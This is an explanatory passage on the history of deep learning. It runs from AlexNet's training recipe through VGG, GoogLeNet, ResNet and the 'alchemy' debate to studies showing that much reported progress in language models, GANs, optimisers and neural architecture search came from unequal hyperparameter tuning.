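A ReLU's slope is 1 for any positive input. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than one with the older tanh function. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet without ReLUs.

### Stretching 1.2 million images

Even ImageNet was too small for 60 million parameters, and the network overfitted badly at first. The group countered this in two ways.

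AlexNet's training program stored each photograph at 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a random patch of 224 by 224 for each use, and flipped some patches left to right. The group counted 2,048 possible versions of every image, from 32 horizontal shifts, 32 vertical shifts and the flip, though these are very similar to one another. The program also shifted the colours at random to imitate changes in lighting, which reduced top-1 error by more than one percentage point. These alterations added almost no training time, because the CPU prepared the next images while the graphics cards trained on the current ones.

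The second method was dropout, which switched off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with probability 0.5 for each training image. Because a unit's usefulness could not depend on particular other units being present, it had to learn features that were useful in many combinations. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

### The training recipe

AlexNet's weights changed after every batch of 128 images. For each weight w, with learning rate ε and average gradient g over the batch, the program computed a step v and added it to the weight:

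new v = 0.9 · v − 0.0005 · ε · w − ε · g

new w = w + new v

The first term, called momentum, keeps 90% of the previous step. If the gradient stays the same for many batches, the steps build up to about ten times the size they would have without it. The second term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The table lists the main settings and marks those that the group found by trial, according to the paper:

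| Setting | Value | How the group chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of convolutional layers | 5 | **Trial**: removing any one raised the error |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | **Trial**: it also lowered the training error |
| Cuts in the learning rate | Divided by 10, three times | **Trial**: by hand, when validation error stopped improving |
| Four constants in the normalisation step | 2, 5, 0.0001, 0.75 | **Trial** on a validation set |
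| Starting learning rate | 0.01 | No reason given |
| Momentum | 0.9 | No reason given |
| Batch size | 128 | No reason given |
| Passes through the data | About 90 | No reason given |
| Dropout probability | 0.5 | Taken from earlier work on dropout |
| Starting biases | 1 in five layers, 0 in the rest | Reasoning: gives the ReLUs positive inputs early on |

LeNet-5's learning rate had followed a schedule fixed in advance. For AlexNet, a person watched the validation error and decided when to cut the rate, which ended at 0.00001. One full training run took five to six days.

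The normalisation step in the table divided each unit's output by a quantity that grew with the outputs of neighbouring maps at the same position. The group took the idea from real neurons, which inhibit their neighbours, and reported that the step lowered top-5 error by 1.2 points.

The paper mostly describes the finished network, but the museum's release of the 2012 source code in March 2025 adds some of the history. According to Hsu, AlexNet has had many versions, and a team at Google, which owned the rights, helped the museum work out which one to publish. Many programs called "AlexNet" on the code-sharing site GitHub are reconstructions from the paper. An abstract by Krizhevsky and colleagues on the conference's website seems to describe an earlier version, with 500,000 units and a top-5 error of 18.9% on the 2010 contest data, compared with 650,000 units and 17.0% for the published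 network. Neither the paper nor Hsu gives the number of training runs, but each full run took five to six days, so the bedroom computer could have completed at most about 70 in a year.

### The 2012 result

The winning entry combined seven networks. One AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five reduced this to 16.4%. The group then added two networks that it had first trained on all 22,000 ImageNet categories, which lowered the error to 15.3%. The runner-up used several classifiers trained on hand-designed features and had an error of 26.2%. Averaging and additional data account for part of AlexNet's lead, but a single network would still have won by eight points.

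Others quickly copied the approach. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the 2013 winner, the company Clarifai, also averaged several large convolutional networks. Researchers' manual work had largely shifted from designing features to designing networks.

### VGG and GoogLeNet

In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), Simonyan and Zisserman increased the number of layers from 11 to 19 while keeping the rest of the design as constant as they could. Their networks became known as VGG, after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford.

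Simonyan and Zisserman could add this depth because they used small filters. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters cover the same area as one layer of 7 by 7 filters. With C maps going in and out of each layer, the three layers need 3 × 9 × C² = 27C² weights, compared with 49C² for the single layer, and they apply the ReLU three times instead of once. When Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3 by 3 layers with one 5 by 5 layer, top-1 error rose by 7%. Error fell as they added layers, but levelled off at 19 layers.

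Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman took most of the training recipe for their VGG networks from AlexNet, including the momentum, weight decay, starting learning rate and three manual cuts to that rate. But they tested AlexNet's normalisation step by training their 11-layer network with and without it. The step brought no improvement and used more memory and time, so they dropped it.

Poorly chosen starting weights could stop a deep network from learning at all. Simonyan and Zisserman therefore trained their 11-layer network first and copied seven of its layers into the deeper networks before training them. After submitting their paper, they found that a formula for random starting weights, published by Glorot and Bengio in 2010, would have made this unnecessary.

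VGG came second in the 2014 contest with an error of 7.3%, behind GoogLeNet with 6.7%. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues designed GoogLeNet at Google, named it in honour of LeNet, and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). They generally limited themselves to about 1.5 billion multiplications per image to keep the network practical to use. It had a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet.

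GoogLeNet consists mostly of blocks called Inception modules. Each module applies filters of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 to the same input and joins the results. The larger filters would require a lot of computation, so a layer of 1 by 1 filters first reduces the number of feature maps they receive. The first module receives 192 maps, and its 5 by 5 filters produce 32. Connecting them directly would take 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. Reducing the 192 maps to 16 first takes 192 × 16 + 25 × 16 × 32 = 15,872, about a tenth as many.

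This design had some connection to a theorem by Arora and colleagues. They had proved that, under strict conditions, one can build the best network layer by layer, grouping units whose outputs rise and fall together. Such a network would have irregular, sparse connections, which graphics cards handle badly. Szegedy tried to imagine what an algorithm based on the theorem would produce, and approximated it with regular blocks that the hardware could run fast. After two attempts at the layout he had modest gains, and tuning the learning rate and other settings made the network more useful. The group chose the three filter sizes mainly for convenience.

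Szegedy and colleagues wrote that it was "still questionable" whether the theory explained their success, and that better evidence would be an automated system that reached similar designs from the same principles. Programs that design networks followed within a few years, though they mostly searched for designs with high measured accuracy.

### The puzzle behind ResNet

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that people could not keep improving networks by adding layers, at least with ordinary designs. At Microsoft Research, they trained two "plain" networks on ImageNet, one with 18 layers and one with 34. The 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.54% on the validation images, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer one.

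The deeper network also did worse on the training images, so overfitting didn't explain the result. This was strange, because a deeper network can always match a shallower one. If the 34-layer network copies the 18 trained layers and its 16 additional layers pass their input on unchanged, the training error stays the same. So weights that matched the 18-layer network's training error existed, but gradient descent was failing to find them.

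He and colleagues changed the design to make such weights easier to find. They divided the network into blocks of two or three layers and added each block's input to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Let x be the input to a block, F(x) what its layers compute, and y the output. In a plain block, y = F(x), so the layers must learn the whole output. In a residual block, y = F(x) + x, so they learn only the difference between output and input, called the residual, which gives ResNet its name. For example, if the best output for an input of 1.00 is 1.02, the layers of a plain block must produce 1.02, while those of a residual block need to produce only 0.02. If the best output is the input itself, training can push the block's weights towards zero, and x passes through unchanged. Adding x requires no new weights.

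With this change, the 18-layer network had an error of 27.88%, almost the same as before, but the 34-layer network's error fell from 28.54% to 25.03%. The plain and residual versions had the same number of parameters, so this is strong evidence that the added connection caused the improvement.

It is less certain why residual connections help. Kaiming He and his colleagues expected most blocks to need only small changes to their input. As predicted, the layer outputs they measured were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in deeper residual networks. Another explanation is that the derivative of y is F′(x) + 1, so the error signal can reach earlier layers even when F′(x) is tiny. But the researchers thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be why deep plain networks trained poorly. Those networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's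 outputs during training, and their measured gradients were a healthy size. Training three times as long did not solve the problem either. The researchers suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for later work.

Residual networks still needed adjustments by hand. A 110-layer version for CIFAR-10 did not start learning properly at a learning rate of 0.1, so the group used 0.01 for about 400 steps and then went back to 0.1. For ImageNet networks of 50 layers or more, they redesigned the blocks to limit training time. More depth did not always help. A 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10 fitted its training images almost perfectly but had a test error of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for the best 110-layer run.

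On ImageNet, a 152-layer network reached a top-5 error of 4.49%, and a combination of six networks won the 2015 contest with 3.57%. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a trained person gets about 5% wrong on this task. The winning error fell to 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers then ended the classification contest.

The designs changed a great deal in three years, but the training recipe changed much less:

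| | AlexNet | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with weights | 8 | 11 to 19 | 18 to 152 |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Lowering the rate | Divide by 10 when progress stalls | Same | Same |
| Images per batch | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Dropout | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contest top-5 error | 15.3% | 7.3% | 3.57% |

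### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, received an award for lasting influence at NIPS, the field's main conference. In his talk he said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, *LeCun vs Rahimi*, 2017). According to a news report quoted in Bownds's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018), Rahimi argued that researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and others failed, and had no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another. François Chollet, also at Google, added that people relied on "folklore and magic spells".

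LeCun, who had led the work on the ZIP code reader, replied within days. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would succeed, although it often did in practice.

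Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, said that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He respected people who could build working systems by intuition, but wanted them to explain what they knew through simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn it. His co-author Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, similarly asked for controlled experiments like those physicists run, in place of "trying things until they work". Recht also observed that people adjust their architectures until gradient descent can fit them, which makes design methods hard to separate from training methods.

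ResNet fits that last description, since Kaiming He and colleagues changed the architecture because gradient descent could not train the old one. It also supports LeCun's argument, because the design worked before anyone could fully explain it. Yet the comparison of 18-layer and 34-layer networks, with and without the added connection, is the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi wanted. Rahimi and LeCun disagreed more about how much research already met that standard than about how research should proceed.

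Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, later also called deep learning "alchemy", according to VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, and LeCun again defended engineering against people who expect too much of theory. In the Google DeepMind paper *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen still describes AI as advancing largely through "alchemical" experimentation.

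AlexNet's normalisation step is the clearest support for Rahimi's argument. It had a biological rationale, four constants tuned on validation data and a reported gain, but Simonyan and Zisserman found it useless in a network only three layers deeper. Testing it required training one additional network, and each of their networks took two to three weeks to train on four graphics cards. Researchers therefore had a practical reason to keep a recipe that worked without testing every part of it.

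## The retuned LSTM, and how much reported progress was tuning

Researchers who published a new network design usually reported that it did better than older ones, but they had often put more effort into tuning their own network than the ones they compared it with. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom tested how much this mattered in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) by using the same tuning program on three language model designs. The oldest, the LSTM from 1997, beat both newer designs on two of the three datasets.

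### The LSTM and perplexity

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reads one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, its cell state, from each word to the next. At every word it updates each number c in the list:

new c = f · c + i · j

Here j is a new value based on the current word, and f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes for each word. The LSTM keeps what it has stored when f is near 1 and i is near 0, and discards it when f is near 0.

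Researchers score such models by perplexity, which depends on the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64, the product is 1/4,096 and the perplexity is 8, the same as if it had chosen among eight equally likely words each time.

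### One tuner for three designs

The LSTM's two rivals, both from 2016, were the recurrent highway network, designed by people, and the NAS cell, found by a search program. Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of parameters, either 10 or 24 million. Google's tuning program Vizier chose the learning rate, the weight decay, several dropout rates and how to divide the parameters between the word representations and the rest of the network. The group let it run until the results seemed to stop improving, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

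The main datasets were Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of English text, and Wikitext-2, which is about twice as large. The table gives test perplexities, with the retuned networks at 24 million parameters:

| Design | Penn Treebank, best earlier result | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 | 75.6 |
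| NAS cell | 62.4 (54 million) | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Retuning moved the LSTM from last place in the earlier results to first. Even a version with 10 million parameters reached a perplexity of 59.6 on Penn Treebank. Merity and colleagues, working independently at the same time, got an LSTM down to 57.3.

Some of the LSTM's progress came from new techniques. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014) reported a perplexity of 78.4 for an LSTM with hand-set training settings, but that LSTM lacked two later techniques, each of which improved the retuned network by about five or six points. Wikitext-2 results give a cleaner measure of tuning alone, because a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on that dataset with settings tuned for Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2. That ten-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between designs.

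Melis and colleagues also retrained their best networks from different random starting weights. Scores on Penn Treebank varied by about 0.4, and they concluded that a gap of 1.0 was reliable. By that standard the LSTM beat the NAS cell, 58.3 to 59.7. But they had tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers, and the NAS cell with only one. The one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, almost the same as the NAS cell. On a third dataset, Enwik8, where models predict single characters, the LSTM and the highway network tied, and a published highway network that had trained about ten times as long beat both. The evidence that the newer designs owed their lead to tuning is therefore good, but the evidence that the LSTM is the better design is weaker. The researchers described the three designs as closely matched.

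### Hand tuning, grids and random search

Hand tuning usually ends when the student doing it is satisfied or the deadline arrives, according to *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020). Researchers call hand tuning "babysitting" or "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent.

In grid search, a program tries every combination of the values on people's list, so the number of trials multiplies with each new setting. Five values for each of six settings make 5⁶ = 15,625 trials, about ten times as many as Vizier needed. (Melis and colleagues give "nearly 8000", because they calculated 6⁵.)

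Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, argued that choosing combinations of settings at random works better than using a grid. If there are two settings and only one, such as the learning rate, has much effect, a three-by-three grid tests just three learning rates, three times each. Nine random trials test nine different learning rates and nine values of the other setting.

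Suppose good learning rates fill one fifth of the range, and nobody knows which fifth. A grid that tests the middle of each third of the range has a 67% chance of hitting a good value. Nine random trials have an 87% chance (1 − 0.8⁹).

Random search loses its advantage if both settings matter equally, because a trial then succeeds only if both values fall in the right fifth. The grid's chance is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 44%, while the random trials' chance drops to 1 − 0.96⁹, or 31%. In simulations with three and five settings, Bergstra and Bengio likewise found that a few grids were best when every setting mattered equally, though most grids did worse than random search.

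In practice, few settings matter much. Bergstra and Bengio tuned small neural networks with seven settings on eight image datasets, and found that one to four settings had a strong effect on each dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but which other settings mattered varied by dataset, so nobody could have planned the right grid in advance. Eight random trials did as well as or better than earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 trials.

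Random search did less well against an expert. In 2007 Larochelle and colleagues, including Bergstra and Bengio, had tuned a deep belief network, an older type of network with up to 32 settings, by hand and with small grids, using 41 trials on average. For the 2012 paper, Bergstra and Bengio ran 128 random trials on each dataset. Compared with the 2007 results, they found a better network on one dataset, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The expert could learn from each result before choosing the next trial, which random search cannot do.

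### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation automates this learning from earlier trials. As Escalante (2020) explains in *Automated Machine Learning*, the program fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far. The surrogate takes little compute to run and predicts how well untried settings would do. A formula called the acquisition function uses those predictions to pick the next trial. The program then trains the network, adds the result to its data and repeats.

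Vizier's acquisition function was expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial is predicted to beat the best result so far. Suppose the lowest loss is 3.0. If the surrogate predicts a loss of 2.9 for setting A with near certainty, the expected improvement is 0.1. If setting B is equally likely to give 2.6 or 3.4, its expected improvement is half of 0.4, or 0.2, because a result worse than the current best counts as zero improvement. The program tries B, although B's average prediction is no better than the current best.

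People still decide which settings to search and over what range. The search program also has settings of its own, as *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020) points out, and this may be one reason few deep learning researchers used such tools. Another was the computation needed to run many trials. According to the abstract of *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, people had traditionally done the tuning because they can be very efficient when only a few trials are possible.

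### Image generators and optimisers

Other researchers found similar effects outside language modelling. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven kinds of generative adversarial network (GAN), which differ mainly in their loss. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. The researchers used one architecture for nearly all of the seven, ran 100 random trials for each kind on each of four datasets, and retrained the best version 50 times. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 years on one graphics card.

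Lucic and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. The ranking depended on the dataset. Of the seven GANs, WGAN GP had the worst score on MNIST (20.3, against 6.7 for the best) and the best on the face dataset CelebA (30.0, against 65.6 for the worst). They concluded that most GANs can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that a "bad" GAN with a lot of tuning can beat a "good" one with little.

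They also found no evidence that any newer kind of GAN consistently beat the version from the original 2014 paper. The plain WGAN may be an exception. In their table, its average score was better (lower) than the original's on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 on MNIST, well within the variation between runs. The study used small images and a single architecture, so the kinds of GAN could differ more in larger networks.

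Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, studied optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Several earlier studies had found that Adam, a popular newer optimiser, gave less accurate networks than gradient descent with momentum, the method behind AlexNet. Adam scales the step separately for each weight:

step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

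Here m is an average of the weight's recent gradients and v is an average of their squares. Most researchers leave ε at 0.00000001, because it was originally meant only to prevent division by zero. But when ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is almost the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like momentum. So with enough tuning, Adam should never do worse than momentum.

Choi and colleagues first repeated an earlier comparison in which the researchers had tuned only the learning rate, and Adam again did worse. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimisers reached nearly the same error. In another comparison, the ranking reversed. The best value of ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, and it was 9,475 for a ResNet trained on ImageNet with a variant of Adam.

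Tuning helped the newer method here, unlike in the language model study, where it had helped the older one. Some differences remained after careful tuning. On one language task, Adam reached the target error in 60% as many steps as momentum. Choi and colleagues chose the ranges for each optimiser after trial runs and from experience, so their comparison also depended partly on human skill.

### What papers left out

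When researchers tune by hand, readers can rarely tell whether a comparison was fair. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) gives two reasons it may be unfair. People are better at tuning methods they know, and they may have an interest in finding good settings for the method they prefer.

Readers could check for this if papers reported the tuning, but few did. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) examined 50 papers from a 2018 language processing conference. About 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched. The researchers also tuned a well-known question-answering model whose designers had not reported how they tuned it or how much computation that took. They needed 55 random trials, or about 18 days on a graphics card, before they could expect to match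 its published score.

Much of the knowledge about tuning also stays with individuals. Two people who tune the same network by hand make different choices, which is why Dodge and colleagues called manual tuning the least reproducible kind of search. Reporting the number of trials only partly solves this, because an expert starts with a narrower range of plausible values, and the experience behind that range is hard to measure.

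Hand tuning remained common after researchers published these criticisms. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) surveyed 99 studies that use deep learning to predict how software performs under different settings, and found hand tuning in 63 of them.

### Reporting the budget

Dodge and colleagues proposed a checklist for papers and a way to show results for every budget. From the scores of a random search, they estimate the best score that a researcher could expect after n trials:

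expected best = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or lower. Suppose four trials gave accuracies of 36, 37, 38 and 40%. One trial has an expected score of 37.75%, the plain average. For two trials the formula gives 38.56%.

This method shows that the better model can depend on the number of tuning trials. In rating film reviews, a simple statistical classifier had higher expected accuracy than a convolutional network with fewer than ten trials, but lower with more. Reporting only the best score after 50 trials would hide this.

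Tang, Lee and colleagues showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that the estimate tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased one. In the example, the formula can count the same trial twice. Averaging the better score over the six possible pairs of different trials gives 38.83% instead of 38.56%. The error is small here, but it could matter when two models have similar scores.

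Melis and colleagues suggested "leagues" with fixed computing budgets, so that researchers would compare only models that had received similar effort. Google researchers wrote down what experienced people do. *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023) advises engineers to separate the "scientific" settings that an experiment is meant to test from the rest, and to retune the rest where a fair comparison requires it. For example, a team that changes the batch size should retune most other settings, above all the learning rate. Three of the playbook's five authors had also worked on the optimiser study with Choi.

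### Optimisers for language models, 2025 and 2026

Unequal tuning still distorted comparisons in the 2020s. By then most language model developers used AdamW, a version of Adam, and many papers claimed that a new optimiser could train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) that many of these papers had compared their optimiser with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast.

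Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and cycled through all the settings until no change helped. They then compared how much text each optimiser needed to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion words and another optimiser needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4. No optimiser had a speedup above 1.4, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the best was only about 1.1.

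Even careful studies can disagree. Semenov and colleagues, who ran a similar benchmark at about the same time, ranked an optimiser called Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the main cause was batch size, which the two groups had chosen to suit different hardware.

Muon, which adjusts the update for a whole matrix of weights at once, has since become more widely used. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Wen and colleagues had predicted from their smaller models that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Their prediction may not hold at larger sizes, or the developers may have had other reasons for choosing Muon.

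Newer comparisons suggest that whether Muon beats AdamW depends partly on what researchers hold equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every main comparison with equal data, but AdamW led on language models with equal training time, because Muon's updates took longer to compute. Muon was also more sensitive to tuning. With one randomly chosen set of settings, its expected score was 13.7% worse than with the best set, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared small models trained with tuned versions of both optimisers. Muon always reached a lower loss in pretraining, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models did better after further training on a specific task.

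*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, recommends giving each one a comparable tuning budget and lists nine kinds of settings that researchers should tune in AdamW before claiming that another optimiser beats it.

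## Neural architecture search, where a program chooses the design

The tuning program that Melis and colleagues used could change an LSTM's learning rate and the width of its layers, but not how the network's parts were connected. In neural architecture search (NAS), a program chooses the connections too. The method became prominent in 2016, when two researchers at Google used it on 800 graphics cards to find image classifiers almost as accurate as the best human designs. Two years later, a search needed only a few days on a single card. But in 2019 other researchers found that networks picked at random from the same sets of possible designs were nearly as good as the ones the searches found. Eight people designed the Transformer by hand, and it became the standard network for language models.

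### How a network learned to design networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) represented a neural network as a list of numbers. For each layer of an image classifier, the program chose a filter height and a filter width, each from 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the number of filters, from 24, 36, 48 or 64. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 kinds of layer, so there are 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible 15-layer networks, before counting connections that skip layers.

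A second network, a small LSTM called the controller, wrote these lists. Much like a language model, it gave a probability to every permitted value at each step, drew one value according to those probabilities, and used it as input for the next step. The program then built the network that the list described and trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 small images from CIFAR-10. It measured the network's accuracy on another 5,000 images, and the cube of that accuracy became the controller's reward. Cubing widens the gaps between high accuracies, so 90% and 95% give rewards of about 0.73 and 0.86.

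The controller learned from these rewards by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they led to a high reward. For each choice a on the list, the program changed the controller's weights in proportion to

(R − b) × gradient of log P(a)

Here R is the reward, b is a running average of earlier results, and P(a) is the probability the controller gave to the choice. Suppose b is 0.70. If a network's reward is 0.75, the update raises the probability of every choice on its list, and if the reward is 0.60, the update lowers them all. A bad choice in a good network therefore becomes more likely too, so the controller needs many examples to tell good choices from bad ones.

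Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time, one per graphics card, and 12,800 in all. They took the one with the best validation accuracy, ran a small grid search over its learning rate and three other settings, and trained it fully. The results depended on how much they left to the controller:

| What the controller designed | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 15 layers, with no choice of step size for the filters | 5.50% |
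| 20 layers, including the step sizes | 6.01% |
| 39 layers, with two pooling layers (which shrink the image) at set positions | 4.47% |
| The same 39 layers, after the researchers added 40 filters to each | 3.65% |

The last figure, which the paper's abstract gives, is partly the result of human work. DenseNet, a human design, had an error of 3.74%, and a newer version had 3.46%. Zoph and Le did not consider the newer version an exact comparison because it saved parameters with a technique they had not used.

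The controller also designed the NAS cell, which later lost to the retuned LSTM.

### From 22,400 GPU-days to four

Researchers measure the cost of a search in GPU-days, meaning one graphics card running for one day. According to Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, the 2016 search took 28 days on 800 cards, or 22,400 GPU-days. (A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks, which would halve the total.)

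Zoph and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching for small parts of a network rather than a whole one. They had noticed that the best hand-made designs, such as ResNet, repeat the same block many times. Their controller made 50 choices to describe two blocks, called cells. One cell kept the image size and the other halved it. The researchers then stacked copies of both cells to build a network called NASNet. The search took four days on 500 faster GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days.

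Because a cell does not depend on the size of the image, the researchers could search on CIFAR-10 and use the result on ImageNet, where a search would have taken far more computation. The largest NASNet classified 82.7% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, 1.2 points better than the best published human design, with 28% less computation.

Most of the remaining computation went into training each candidate for a long time, after which the program recorded its accuracy and discarded its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) kept the weights and shared them between candidates. It defined one large network containing every permitted operation and connection, and each candidate was a part of that network. Candidates that used the same operation in the same place used the same weights. The program, called ENAS, alternated between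 training these shared weights on many different candidates and training the controller, with accuracy on a small batch of validation images as the reward. The search took less than 16 hours on one graphics card, and the resulting network had an error of 2.89%.

*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that when candidate designs share weights, none can reach its best performance, because the weights must also suit all the others. The design that looks best during the search may therefore not be the best once each is trained on its own.

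### How DARTS mixes operations

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did without the controller. In ENAS and its predecessors, each choice was all or nothing, so the loss had no slope to follow. DARTS applies all the candidate operations at once and mixes their results:

mixed output = Σ [exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′)] · o(x)

Here x is the input, o(x) is the result of applying operation o to it, and α_o is an adjustable number for that operation. Both sums run over all the candidates. The fraction in brackets is called a softmax, and it turns the α values into positive shares that add up to 1. With three operations and made-up numbers, the calculation looks like this:

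| Operation | α | exp(α) | Share | o(x) | Share × o(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 convolution | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 2.0 | 1.330 |
| Max pooling | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1.0 | 0.245 |
| Passing x on unchanged | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.000 | | 1.620 |

Every α starts at zero, so each operation begins with a share of one third, and the first mixed output here would be 1.17. The shares change smoothly with α, so gradient descent can adjust them. If a higher output would lower the loss, the next step raises the α of the convolution, whose output is above the mixed output, and lowers the other two α values.

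The program alternates between changing the α values to lower the loss on validation data and changing the ordinary weights to lower the loss on training data. Liu and colleagues tested whether separating the data mattered by fitting both the α values and the weights to all of it. The resulting networks had errors of 3.56% and 4.16%, depending on the fitting method, while the best of 24 random designs had an error of 3.29%.

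When the search ends, the program keeps the operations with the largest shares and drops the others. In the example, the output would change from 1.62 to 2.0, so the final network is not quite the one the search was improving. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch. They ran the search four times, retrained the four resulting networks briefly and chose the best.

This table compares the searches, with figures mostly from Liu and colleagues. It includes AmoebaNet, a Google design found by evolution, in which a program makes small random changes to the better designs in a population:

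| Search | GPU-days | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 22,400 | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 3.3 million | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.8 million | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 4.6 million | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 4 | 3.3 million | 2.76% |
| Best of 24 random designs | 4 | 3.2 million | 3.29% |

The computation needed for a search fell by a factor of several thousand, but the errors are harder to compare because all the networks except the first were trained with cutout, which hides part of each training image. Cutout lowered NASNet-A's error from 3.41% to 2.65%. That 0.76-point drop is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the four later searches.

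### Random designs from the same search space

Researchers who proposed new search methods usually compared them with random search, but ran random search on only a small budget. Pham and colleagues, for example, tried a single random design. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, ran random search in the same search space as DARTS and with a similar budget.

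Researchers tested two versions of random search. With early stopping, the program trained many random designs for one pass through the data, kept the best quarter and trained those four times as long, then repeated the selection. It tried more than 700 designs in nine GPU-days. With weight sharing, the program trained one set of shared weights on random designs, used those weights to score thousands more, and retrained the best from scratch.

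| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |

Random search with weight sharing won on Penn Treebank partly by luck, since a second run reached a perplexity of only 56.5. On CIFAR-10, six runs of it averaged 2.92% error, so DARTS seems to have kept a small lead. Li and Talwalkar had also tuned several settings of their random method. Still, random search achieved most of what DARTS did without using its method of choosing designs.

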